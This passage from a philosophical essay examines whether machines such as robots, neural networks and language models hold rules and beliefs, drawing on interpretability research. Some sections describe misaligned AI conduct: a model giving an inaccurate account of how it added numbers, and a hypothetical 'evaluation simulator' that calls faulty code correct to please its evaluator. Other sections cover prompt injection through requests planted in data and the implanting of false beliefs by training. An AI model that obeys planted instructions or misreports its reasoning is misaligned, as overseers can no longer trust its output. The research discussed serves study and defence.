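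Searle thought that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who program and use it. This is true of the text file about snow, whose meaning is derived, like that of "%", which means percent because people use it that way. Suppose a programmer replaces "the door is shut" with "Q7" throughout the caretaker robot's lists and program. The robot now writes Q7 in list A when the door shuts, and still opens the door before it carries a parcel through. A visitor who watched it for long enough could work out what Q7 stood for. So if Q7 means anything to the robot, that meaning can't depend on English. If someone replaced "snow is white" with "Q7" in the text file, a visitor couldn't work out what Q7 stood for by watching, because the file doesn't do anything.

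The language of thought hypothesis leaves open how the simplest inner symbols get their meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, one family of theories starts from the idea that a symbol means dogs because dogs cause it to occur. But a fox seen in bad light may cause it too. These theories must therefore explain why the symbol means "dog", which makes the person who sees the fox mistaken, rather than "dog or fox", which would make them right. Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984.

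The robot faces the same problem if its sensor has a switch that closes when a magnet on the door comes near. Someone sticks a fridge magnet on the sensor while the door is open, and the robot writes Q7. To call this an error, we need a reason to think that Q7 doesn't mean "the door is shut or there is a fridge magnet on the sensor". We could count only causes under normal conditions, which excludes the fridge magnet. But the switch also closes under normal conditions, so Q7 might mean that the switch is closed. The sensor's purpose would rule this out, but that purpose comes from the designers, so Searle could say that the meaning is derived after all.

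The robot's behaviour is also evidence of what Q7 means. When Q7 is one of its goals, the robot pushes the door, not the switch, which favours "the door is shut". But a symbol's role inside the program isn't enough to settle its meaning. The same control program could run in a computer game with a simulated building, and Q7 would then be about a door in the game. Some philosophers therefore combine a symbol's inner role with its outside causes. None of these theories has won general agreement, but they are meant to explain human thoughts too, so the lack of an accepted theory doesn't show that the robot's symbols are meaningless, any more than it shows that a person's thoughts are.

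### Does belief need consciousness?

The AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can have beliefs. Searle replied that a theory with this result must be false. He said that real beliefs have a direction of fit and can be strong or weak, nervous, dogmatic or superstitious. The caretaker robot's lists have different directions of fit. A programmer could add a number to each line in list A to show how certain it is, but it is much less clear what would make one of these lines a nervous belief.

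In 2010 Searle restated the conclusion of his Chinese room argument as the claim that running a program isn't enough for consciousness or for having thoughts about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument was about understanding and doesn't directly support a claim about consciousness. Someone could hold that a program can produce understanding without consciousness.

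*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later essay with the same title as Stich's, argues that beliefs differ from subdoxastic states because they dispose a person to have certain conscious experiences. People keep their beliefs while asleep because the disposition remains. The essay's example is a person who is disposed to judge that a grammatical rule holds, and who believes that if it holds then Chomsky is mistaken, but who isn't disposed to conclude that he is. It seems more natural to say that this person believes the rule and is reasoning badly, even though Stich's test of inferential integration suggests that their state is subdoxastic.

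The consequence for machines depends on which kind of consciousness belief requires. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block 1995) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, from access consciousness, which is availability for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. Access is a role, so the lines in list A could have something like it if the robot used them to answer visitors as well as to plan. If belief requires experience, a complete description of the robot's rules and symbols might not settle whether it believes anything, because there is no accepted theory of which machines, if any, have experiences, and the language of thought hypothesis doesn't provide one.

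One reason to doubt that belief requires experience is that "the door is shut" in list A explains why the robot opened the door, and the explanation is equally good whether or not the robot feels anything. A defender of the requirement can reply that beliefs do more than explain actions, because people also criticise each other for holding unreasonable ones. If the robot kept "the door is shut" in list A while its camera showed the door open, its owner would call an engineer and probably wouldn't think the robot was being unreasonable. But the owner might think differently about a robot that could defend its mistake, consider the evidence against it and change its mind.

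## Where are the rules in a neural network?

The caretaker robot's owner could read list A, but a neural network has no such list. It consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and people choose hardly any of those numbers.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by 1, adds the results and subtracts 1.5. It outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Changing 1.5 to 0.5 makes it compute "or". The numbers that stay the same from one input to the next (1, 1 and 1.5) are weights, in a broad sense, and the numbers that go in and come out are activations. A large language model has billions of weights. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly to reduce the network's errors.

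A language model also has a context window, which is the text it can take into account. This usually contains the user's request, any documents that came with it, and what the model has written so far. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes activations from the tokens, uses the activations to choose the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

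Which part of a neural network counts as the program depends on the interpreter, as it did for Turing's universal machine. For the processor, the program is the code that multiplies and adds, and the weights are data. But once that code is fixed, changing a weight affects how the network treats every later input, while changing an activation affects only the current one. Relative to the network, then, the weights belong to the program and the activations are data. The context is also data, because the network reads it, though parts of it can also work as instructions.

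Although the weights are written in a file, the rule the network follows is built in. The file contains the number 1.5, but the rule "output 1 only if both inputs are 1" isn't written there. The Mark I Perceptron, a neural network from around 1960, didn't have a file, since its weights were the positions of knobs that electric motors turned.

### Sentences without separate parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper is best known for a dilemma about such networks. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain in a classical machine, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. If a network's representations have no parts, the link between the two abilities is unexplained, since an engineer could build a network with only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that if the representations do have parts, and the network's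 operations respond to them, the network is only a way of building a classical machine, as transistors are.

Paul Smolensky looked for a position in between. He showed how a network could represent a structured sentence without giving each part its own place. For a small example, let the pair (1, 1) stand for John and (1, −1) for Mary. Let (1, 1) also stand for the role of lover and (1, −1) for the role of loved. To put a name in a role, multiply each number in the name by each number in the role:

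| | Activations of four units |
|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Mary as loved | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| John loves Mary (the sum) | 2, 0, 0, 2 |
| Mary loves John (made the same way) | 2, 0, 0, −2 |

Although none of the four units stands for John or Mary, another part of the network can identify the lover by adding the first two numbers together and the last two together. For "John loves Mary" the sums are 2 and 2, which is John's pattern doubled. For "Mary loves John" they are 2 and −2, which is Mary's pattern doubled.

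Tim van Gelder argued in 1990 that a representation has structure if there are reliable ways to build it from its parts and get them back, even if the parts don't occur in it. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that only something tokened, or actually present, can have effects. On this view, John's pattern can't cause anything, because it isn't tokened in 2, 0, 0, 2. If the network recovers the pattern first, it then has a separate symbol, as a classical machine would. David Chalmers trained a network to turn the compressed pattern for a sentence such as "John loves Michael" directly into the pattern for "Michael is loved by John", and it also worked on sentences that he had left out of that training. The network was using the structure without first recovering the parts, though only in sentences of a very simple form.

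### Adding on a circle

These arguments were about what networks could do in principle. Researchers have since examined what trained networks actually do, and addition is again a useful test. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do modular addition, in which sums wrap around as they do on a clock, where 10 + 3 makes 1. Their main network was a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, and it added numbers from 0 to 112, with sums returning to 0 at 113.

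There are 12,769 pairs of such numbers, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest, as if it had learned each sum separately. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method it had learned:

1. The network places each number on a circle by computing the cosine and sine of an angle proportional to it.
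2. It adds the two angles using formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The total wraps round by itself, because a full turn leads back to the start.
3. It gives every possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer is at an angle of zero, so it scores highest.

On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The network therefore used five circles, and counting up to 113 goes round them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times respectively. On the first circle, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. On the second, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99. If all five circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

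When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and when the researchers replaced the scores with this sum, it did the task slightly better than the network.

No symbol in the network states a trigonometric formula, and nobody designed the network to use one. But particular weights carry out each step, so the rule is built in. (AI researchers often call an ability emergent if it appears in training without anyone having designed it. Many rules that are emergent in their sense are built in by the definitions used here.)

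### The clock and the pizza

Two devices can compute the same sums by different procedures, as the adders in the discussion of Stabler did. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that trained networks do this too. They called the method of adding angles the clock, and argued that a network with a simpler design used another method, which they called the pizza.

The pizza method starts with the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 10 and 2, 11 and 1, and 8 and 4 each add up to 12, and their midpoints all lie on the vertical line through the centre. Every other total has its own line, so a network can identify the total by finding which line the midpoint is on. Unlike the clock method, the pizza method doesn't need to multiply one input by the other.

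This fails for 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. Zhong and colleagues used addition that wraps round at 59, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still caused errors. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three, while the clock network got them all right with three. The pizza network's scores for correct answers also depended strongly on how far apart the two inputs were, while the clock network's depended on this much less.

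Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there were two methods. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the first-layer units by frequency, and studied each group as a whole. In both networks the activations formed a flat disc, the shape that midpoints make. Both networks also responded most strongly when the inputs were close together, which had been considered a sign of the pizza method. They concluded that the networks use the same algorithm and that the clock method doesn't occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes a single abstract method behind the apparent differences.

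This question may still be open. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies Zhong and colleagues' measure of how little the scores depend on distance to newly trained networks. It finds values between 0.976 and 0.990, while any network below 0.6 counts as a pizza. The two sides may also be describing different things, since networks could share a first stage and still produce scores that behave differently. In that case, the number of procedures depends partly on how finely one divides them, as it did for the two speakers who look up the same words in a different order.

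### Can researchers read a rule off a network?

The same 2026 paper shows that a formula can fit a network fairly well even when the network is doing something else. Formulas for the clock explained 81% of the variation in an artificial pizza, and formulas for the pizza did equally well on an artificial clock.

Researchers can also miss a rule because they analyse a network with the wrong mathematical tool. Networks that multiply numbers that wrap round at a fixed value had seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from analysing multiplication with a tool suited to addition. Analysed with the right tool, the networks use only a few frequencies and multiply numbers by the familiar method of adding their logarithms. For example, when numbers wrap round at 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second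 power and 6 is the third. Adding the exponents 2 and 3 gives the fifth power, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 is 12, which is 5 after subtracting 7.

More generally, the evidence may not pick out a single rule. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched very small networks that compute simple logical functions and found many different subsets of units that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted a single subset. This matters less if a proposed rule also predicts the result of a new intervention, but it is a good reason to distrust an explanation that only fits what has already been observed.

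One way to be sure which rule a network follows is to build the rule in. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program that reverses a word pairs each position with the one equally far from the other end and copies the letter across. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. The compiler turns the pairing into settings for these heads and can turn other steps into lookup tables, as *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) points out that researchers can then test their tools on a network whose method they already know.

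The compiled network contains no copy of the program's text, only numbers that implement it. A programmer wrote the rule, but it is as much built into this network as the trigonometry was.

A method that works on compiled networks may not work on trained ones. Tracr keeps the program's variables separate, which makes them unusually easy to find, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need. A trained network may also solve the task differently. When researchers compared programs of this kind with transformers trained on the same tasks, the attention patterns for reversing a word only partly matched.

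### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models are much harder to examine. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, using a method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). The method builds a substitute for the model out of "features", which are like units but usually respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. Researchers trace how features affect one another in the substitute, then test the result by changing activations in the original model.

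Researchers found that the model used two parallel paths to answer "36+59=". One path estimated the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path used only the last digits, going from a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 to a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. They also traced how the model computed the answer in this longer conversation, and they found the same features as before and saw no sign of carrying.

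The model wrote its description after it gave the answer, so the description can't have produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that left no description behind. The method it wrote down works, and another machine could follow it, but this answer didn't come from that method.

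A written method can affect the model's answer if it comes first. If the model writes "carry the 1", those words are in the context when it computes the next digit. Whether they affect that digit has to be checked in each case, since Lindsey and colleagues also found written reasoning that didn't match the model's internal computation.

The path for last digits does more than recall one sum. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also became active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The same state therefore contributes to sums in very different settings, which is the kind of evidence Evans wanted for tacit knowledge of a rule.

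The researchers say that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to report the successes. Even in those cases, they see only a small part of the model's computation, and they treat each diagram as a hypothesis about the original model. The experiment with *Polymer* supports the claim about last digits more strongly than the diagram does, because it changed the model's answer in a predictable way.

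### Pointing to a procedure

A language model can also pick up a rule from its context, without any change to its weights. If a prompt contains the pairs "hot: cold" and "tall: short" followed by "early:", the model will probably write "late". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for what carries such a rule.

Researchers gave a model called GPT-J many prompts containing examples of a task, such as giving opposites or translating into French, and recorded the outputs of its attention heads. For each task, they averaged each head's output across the prompts, then added together the averages for the ten heads that mattered most. They call the resulting list of numbers a function vector. They then gave the model a single word with no examples and added the vector to the model's activations. Accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In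 a larger model, Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector for opposites also worked in the middle of ordinary sentences.

A function vector doesn't contain the opposites of words. Adding it in the last layers has little effect, which suggests that later parts of the network have to compute the opposites. Todd and colleagues compare it to a reference in a program, which calls a procedure stored somewhere else. It also resembles a labelled button in Fodor's story of the little man who ties shoes. The vector is a data structure, since the network produces it while reading the examples. It helps select what the network does next, but the procedure it selects is built into the weights.

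*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tests whether Llama3-70B can apply a rule to words, whatever the words are. The prompts were patterns of randomly chosen words. After "fig bus fig" and "oak pen oak", for example, the model should complete "tax elm" with "tax", because the third word repeats the first. In other prompts, the third word repeated the second. The model got 95% right.

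Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that seem to divide up the task:

- Heads in early layers register which role a word plays in its group, such as "same as the first".
- Heads in middle layers use the earlier groups to predict which role comes next.
- Heads in late layers find the word that has this role in the last group.

To test this, they used pairs of prompts such as "oak pen oak" and "pen oak oak". The third word, "oak", repeats the first word in one prompt and the second word in the other. When they copied the output of an early head from the second kind of prompt into the first, the model became more likely to complete "tax elm" with "elm". Since the word "oak" was the same in both prompts, the copied output must have carried information about its role. Switching off the most important heads in any of the groups quickly reduced the probability of the right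 answer to almost zero.

The heads that predict the next role are largely the ones that produce function vectors. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that role-predicting heads also appeared in a model its authors trained themselves, so these heads aren't unique to Llama.

Yang and colleagues think their results partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn. On their view, networks can reason abstractly because they develop a form of symbol processing that nobody has to build in. That would put these models on the second horn of the dilemma, as classical machines made of unusual materials. But the outputs of the early and middle heads also contained some information about the particular words, so the roles weren't perfectly abstract. A classical variable contains no trace of its value. This leaves room for Smolensky's view that the symbolic description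 is a good approximation to something less tidy.

### Is a prompt program or data?

The easiest rule to find in a language model is the prompt, such as "Translate this letter into French". It is an explicit rule by the definition used here: a string of symbols that the model reads and applies. Replacing "French" with "German" changes the result. The letter that follows is data, so if it ends with "Please reply in English", the model should translate that sentence rather than obey it.

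Ordinary computers can enforce the distinction between instructions and data. An operating system can mark part of the memory as data, and the processor will not run anything stored there. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) observe that language models have no equivalent mechanism, and measure how well models keep the two apart.

In one of their tests, the instruction is to classify a text about a product launch as positive, negative or neutral. The text ends with an unrelated request for the word for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has carried out the request instead of treating it as part of the text. The researchers also put the same request among the instructions, where the model should carry it out. A model's score is the share of requests that it does not carry out when they appear in the data, counting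 only those that it carries out as instructions.

Without any warning, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13% and 73%. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, though it still carried out hundreds of requests it should have ignored. Further training raised the average score of the other models that the researchers could train to about 96%, but it also made those models worse at carrying out real instructions. Newer models may do better, but the reason for the difficulty matters more than these scores.

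Labels were useless on the robot's two lists for a similar reason. GPT-4's improved prompt put the task and the data between separate labels and included an instruction to obey only the task. But the model had to read the labels and that instruction with the same weights it used for everything else. In the universal machine, by contrast, the table of rules determines which region of the tape the machine carries out, whatever marks are in the other region. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to bring language models closer to this by changing the network's architecture. The same word enters as different activations depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data, but the weights still determine what the network does with that difference.

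A prompt is always data for the network, and parts of it are also program to the extent that the model carries them out. Neither wording nor position determines which parts are program. A hospital might put "No child under eight gets tetracycline" in a model's instructions, or in a leaflet that it asks the model to translate. The model can read the sentence equally well in both places, but the sentence should affect its recommendations only when it appears in the instructions.

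## What would count as a belief in a language model?

A hospital can write "No child under eight gets tetracycline" in a language model's instructions. But the model may also answer correctly that tetracycline stains growing teeth when nothing in its context mentions this. If the model believes this, the belief has to depend on the weights, which contain no line about teeth. In a 1990 paper, Ramsey, Stich and Garon used a small network to argue that such systems might have no beliefs of the common-sense kind.

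### Sixteen sentences in one set of weights

The network was trained to judge sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", which is true, and "fish have legs", which is false. It had sixteen input units, four units in the middle and one output unit. Each sentence was entered as sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. An output near 1 counted as "true" and an output near 0 as "false". The trained network judged all sixteen sentences correctly, and it also correctly judged "cats have legs", which wasn't one of the sixteen, to be true.

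The network stored all its answers in the same 68 connections. As a simpler example, suppose a network has only two weights, multiplies each of two input numbers by its weight, and adds the results. If (1, 1) stands for "dogs have fur" and (1, −1) for "fish have fur", both weights have to be 0.5 for the network to output 1 for the true sentence and 0 for the false one. For it to accept "fish have fur" too, the weights have to become 1 and 0. Both weights change even though the answer about dogs stays the same, so neither weight was specific to dogs or to fish.

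Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs". Its weights were different throughout, and they could find nothing common to both networks that might be the belief that dogs have fur. People normally think of a belief as a separate state, which someone can gain or lose without much else changing, and which may influence one decision but not another. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that if human memory works like these networks, people have no such states.

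The example is also a problem for Fodor's requirement of explicit symbols. If a belief that dogs have fur makes the network answer "true", his requirement implies that some part of the network is a symbol with that content, but no group of weights is a good candidate. Fodor could say that the network has no such belief and only follows a built-in rule for sorting patterns. That is plausible for a network with 68 connections, but less so for a model that uses what it learned about tetracycline to explain a child's stained teeth and suggest a different drug.

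A better reply is that the symbols are in the activations. Fodor required explicit symbols only for thoughts that actually occur, and a network's units take on a particular pattern each time it processes a sentence. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already objected that activations disappear, while people keep beliefs they aren't using. They also thought it wouldn't help to identify a lasting belief with a disposition to produce the right activations, because such dispositions wouldn't be separate states either.

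They were right about storage, but Clouseau's case depends on which beliefs he used. A network could store everything in the same weights and still have separate activations for "the hotel is closed" and "the train is out of service" while it reasons. Lindsey and colleagues found something like this when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The word "Texas" wasn't in the prompt, so the model had supplied an intermediate step that affected its answer. But a feature for Texas does not by itself amount to the thought that Dallas is in Texas.

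### A log of a machine's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes between having a concept active and having an attitude to a proposition. He points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough to identify the attitude, because a system might believe that a war has started or have starting one as a goal.

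Chalmers proposes that researchers aim for "thought logging", building a system that lists another system's attitudes as they change. For a chess machine, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible if a system that believes p also believes "p or q" for every q. The log could instead be limited to occurrent (currently active) attitudes, which Chalmers expects to find in a network's activations. Dispositional attitudes would be in the weights, which allow them to become active.

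For the mobility program, such a log would contain entries like "queen to h5 leaves 39 moves" but not "I should get my queen out early".

Chalmers doesn't require a belief to be a symbol with the form of a sentence. On the theories he draws on, what an inner state represents depends on what it carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. He also includes map-like states, and what he calls generalized attitudes, which even a thermostat could have. A log in English could therefore be accurate even if nothing in the machine resembled an English sentence. Its entries would be explicit to the engineer who reads them, but the machine's states might be explicit only in the weaker sense that the machine can readily use them.

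He finds that current methods are still far from producing such a log. In one of them, causal tracing, researchers look for the place where a model stores a fact. They disrupt the activations for "the Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brings the answer back. By changing weights in that area, they can make the model answer "Rome", and it will then advise tourists to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it still doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed a link between words more than a belief about a tower. Causal tracing also tests one fact at a time, so it can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for.

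Methods that break activations down into features are more open-ended. One study of Claude 3 Sonnet used up to 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But these are mostly features for concepts, and "Australia" and "hot" could both be active in a model that isn't judging that Australia is hot. Chalmers sees some promise in work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who looked for signs that a model had connected a particular name with a particular country. They could then identify propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", though only for a short list of proposition types.

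A model's written reasoning can leave out important steps or describe steps that didn't happen, as Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did. It is therefore not a reliable log, even though it consists of propositions in English.

### Four standards for a belief

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that seems to distinguish what a model takes to be true from what it takes to be false. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether it represents the model's beliefs. The failures in this table are simple illustrations:

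| Standard | What it requires | How a pattern could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It matches the truth on subjects the model should know about | It marks "Paris is in Spain" as true |
| Coherence | It fits together across logically related sentences | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | It works for cities but not for chemistry |
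| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it makes no difference to what the model writes |

Accuracy is a requirement even though beliefs can be false, because researchers need some beliefs they can be fairly sure the model has before they can recognise others, much as a translator starts with sentences about things that both speakers can see. Once researchers have a pattern that works for capital cities, they can use it to look for the model's mistakes on other subjects.

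Researchers usually look for these patterns with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the best-known example, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. A probe could then predict from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

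This alone doesn't show that the network represents the board. The activations might contain only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that. So Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe's output showed a different colour on one square. The network then chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network both represents the board accurately and uses that representation, but only for one game.

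How easily a probe can read the board also depends on the terms used to describe it. Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe to get such a low error rate. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The board was therefore more explicit in the network than it had first appeared, in Kirsh's sense of taking less work to read.

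Probes for truth in general have done less well on coherence. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early methods in 2023 and found that probes trained on ordinary statements did badly on the negations of those statements. Such a probe may have detected a feature that often goes with truth, such as sounding like an encyclopedia. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found that training on statements together with their opposites produced probes that transferred better to other subjects. They also made a model treat some false statements as true by shifting its activations along the direction the probe had found.

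Together, these results support the view that language models have inner states that represent things and affect what they write. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that these states meet several philosophical conditions for representation, including carrying information, having causal power, having a structure that matches what they represent, and arising through a process of selection, which training provides. They also reject the argument that models can't represent the world because developers trained them only to predict words. Chalmers similarly argues that the best way to predict the next word may well require mostly true beliefs about the world.

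But the Othello network could represent a black piece on a square without believing that one was there, just as the mobility program represents a queen on h5 when it is only considering moving one there. Belief is the more natural reading for the network, because it chooses moves that suit the board it represents. Belief is much harder to tell from supposition in a model that writes fiction, answers trick questions and helps people argue for views it has elsewhere called false.

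### Can researchers give a model a belief?

Another way to study the difference is to try to make a model believe something false. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of doing this, using 24 false claims. The claims ranged from believable news stories to obvious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One of the claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (they usually use about 350°F).

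In the first method, the researchers had another model write twenty persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one. In the second, they edited particular weights. In the third, they generated 40,000 documents that presupposed the fact, such as textbook passages and news articles, and trained the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They applied each method to Llama 3.3 70B and tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it stuck to the fact under pressure, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements.

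| Method | Uses the fact in related tasks | Keeps to it when challenged | Looks true to an ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | usually | often not | usually |
| Edited weights | seldom | seldom | seldom |
| Training on documents | usually | usually | usually |

The researchers tested indirectly whether the models used the false fact. In the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get. The researchers also challenged the model by telling it that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, or by having another model argue with it over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the models trained on documents usually defended it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

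The documents were less effective for obvious falsehoods. The model trained to believe the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Ryle would probably have called this a mixed set of dispositions, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum might say that the model stored the two beliefs in separate fragments.

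Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, after implanting 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained the probe to separate the false facts from true statements, and each time tested it on a subject left out of its training. It detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about believable earlier events.

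The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a fact that the probe detects. The probe seemed to rely partly on features for hypothetical situations, which would fit with the model treating the facts as suppositions. But it also used features for how normal a text seems, and the artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe might therefore have been detecting how the model learned a fact rather than whether the model accepted it.

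The prompted models had the false fact written in their context, while the more stable beliefs depended on changes spread through the weights. So an explicit sentence in a language model's context isn't always a better candidate for a belief than weight changes nobody can read.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make sentences in a prompt work like facts learned in training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents written as if thousands of false facts were true, and put each document's false fact in a special tag before it. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked the model about them. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning, even in its written reasoning, that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's answers passed, compared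 with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

The tag, like the labels on the caretaker robot's lists, was useless without rules for using it, and in this case training supplied those rules by changing the model's weights. As a result, the same sentence in the same place came to work more like a belief.

However, the model still gave up its new facts under pressure more often than models trained on a single fact did. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the tag, but acknowledged that it might learn to hide where the fact came from. They checked whether the model's activations pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong", and found few signs that it was silently rejecting the facts. Their standard is also stricter than the one people apply to one another, since a traveller who says "according to the timetable, it leaves at nine"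 usually believes that it does.

### What answers alone can't show

It would be simpler to train a model to report its beliefs honestly and then ask it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that one natural way of doing this can't be guaranteed to work. In one of their examples, a human engineer checks a model's answers about whether pieces of code are correct. Suppose the engineer checks a thousand programs without making a mistake, and rewards the model for each right answer. Two different models could get a perfect score:

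- An honest model gives the answer that it considers most probable.
- An evaluation simulator gives the answer that it expects the engineer to consider right.

Now both models examine a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest model reports the fault, while the simulator says the code is correct, although both may have found the fault. No one could have distinguished the models by their thousand earlier answers, so training based only on those answers might produce either one.

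The theorem states this more generally. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and that the training method has no preference among models that perform equally well. Training may then produce the simulator instead of an honest model. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and a model can learn to predict them, then under some further conditions every fully capable model will be a simulator, because simulators earn the most reward.

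The proof doesn't show that simulators are likely. A training method might favour honest models for another reason, such as honesty being simpler to learn, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that also examine a model's activations. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Without these assumptions, it would be harder even to define an honest answer. They treat the model's beliefs as a map of causes and probabilities that it already has, so the theorem is about eliciting beliefs and doesn't establish whether a machine has any.

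It still counts against using answers as the only test of belief. The honest model and the simulator could give the same answers for years, and a follower of Dennett would have to wait for a case where their predicted answers differed. A probe might distinguish them sooner, but not if researchers train it only on programs the engineer has labelled. It could then learn to detect what the engineer would think, for the same reason the model could. Herrmann and Levinstein's other standards matter because a pattern could be accurate on every labelled example and still not be what the model believes.

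### Agents that write down what they see

Some AI systems keep a text file of sentences that look like beliefs. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put a group of such agents in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent started with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. Whenever an agent observed something, a program added a sentence to that agent's memory file. The program then selected the memories that seemed most important and relevant and gave them to a language model, GPT-3.5, which drew general conclusions and wrote a plan for the day. The program added the conclusions and the plan to the file too.

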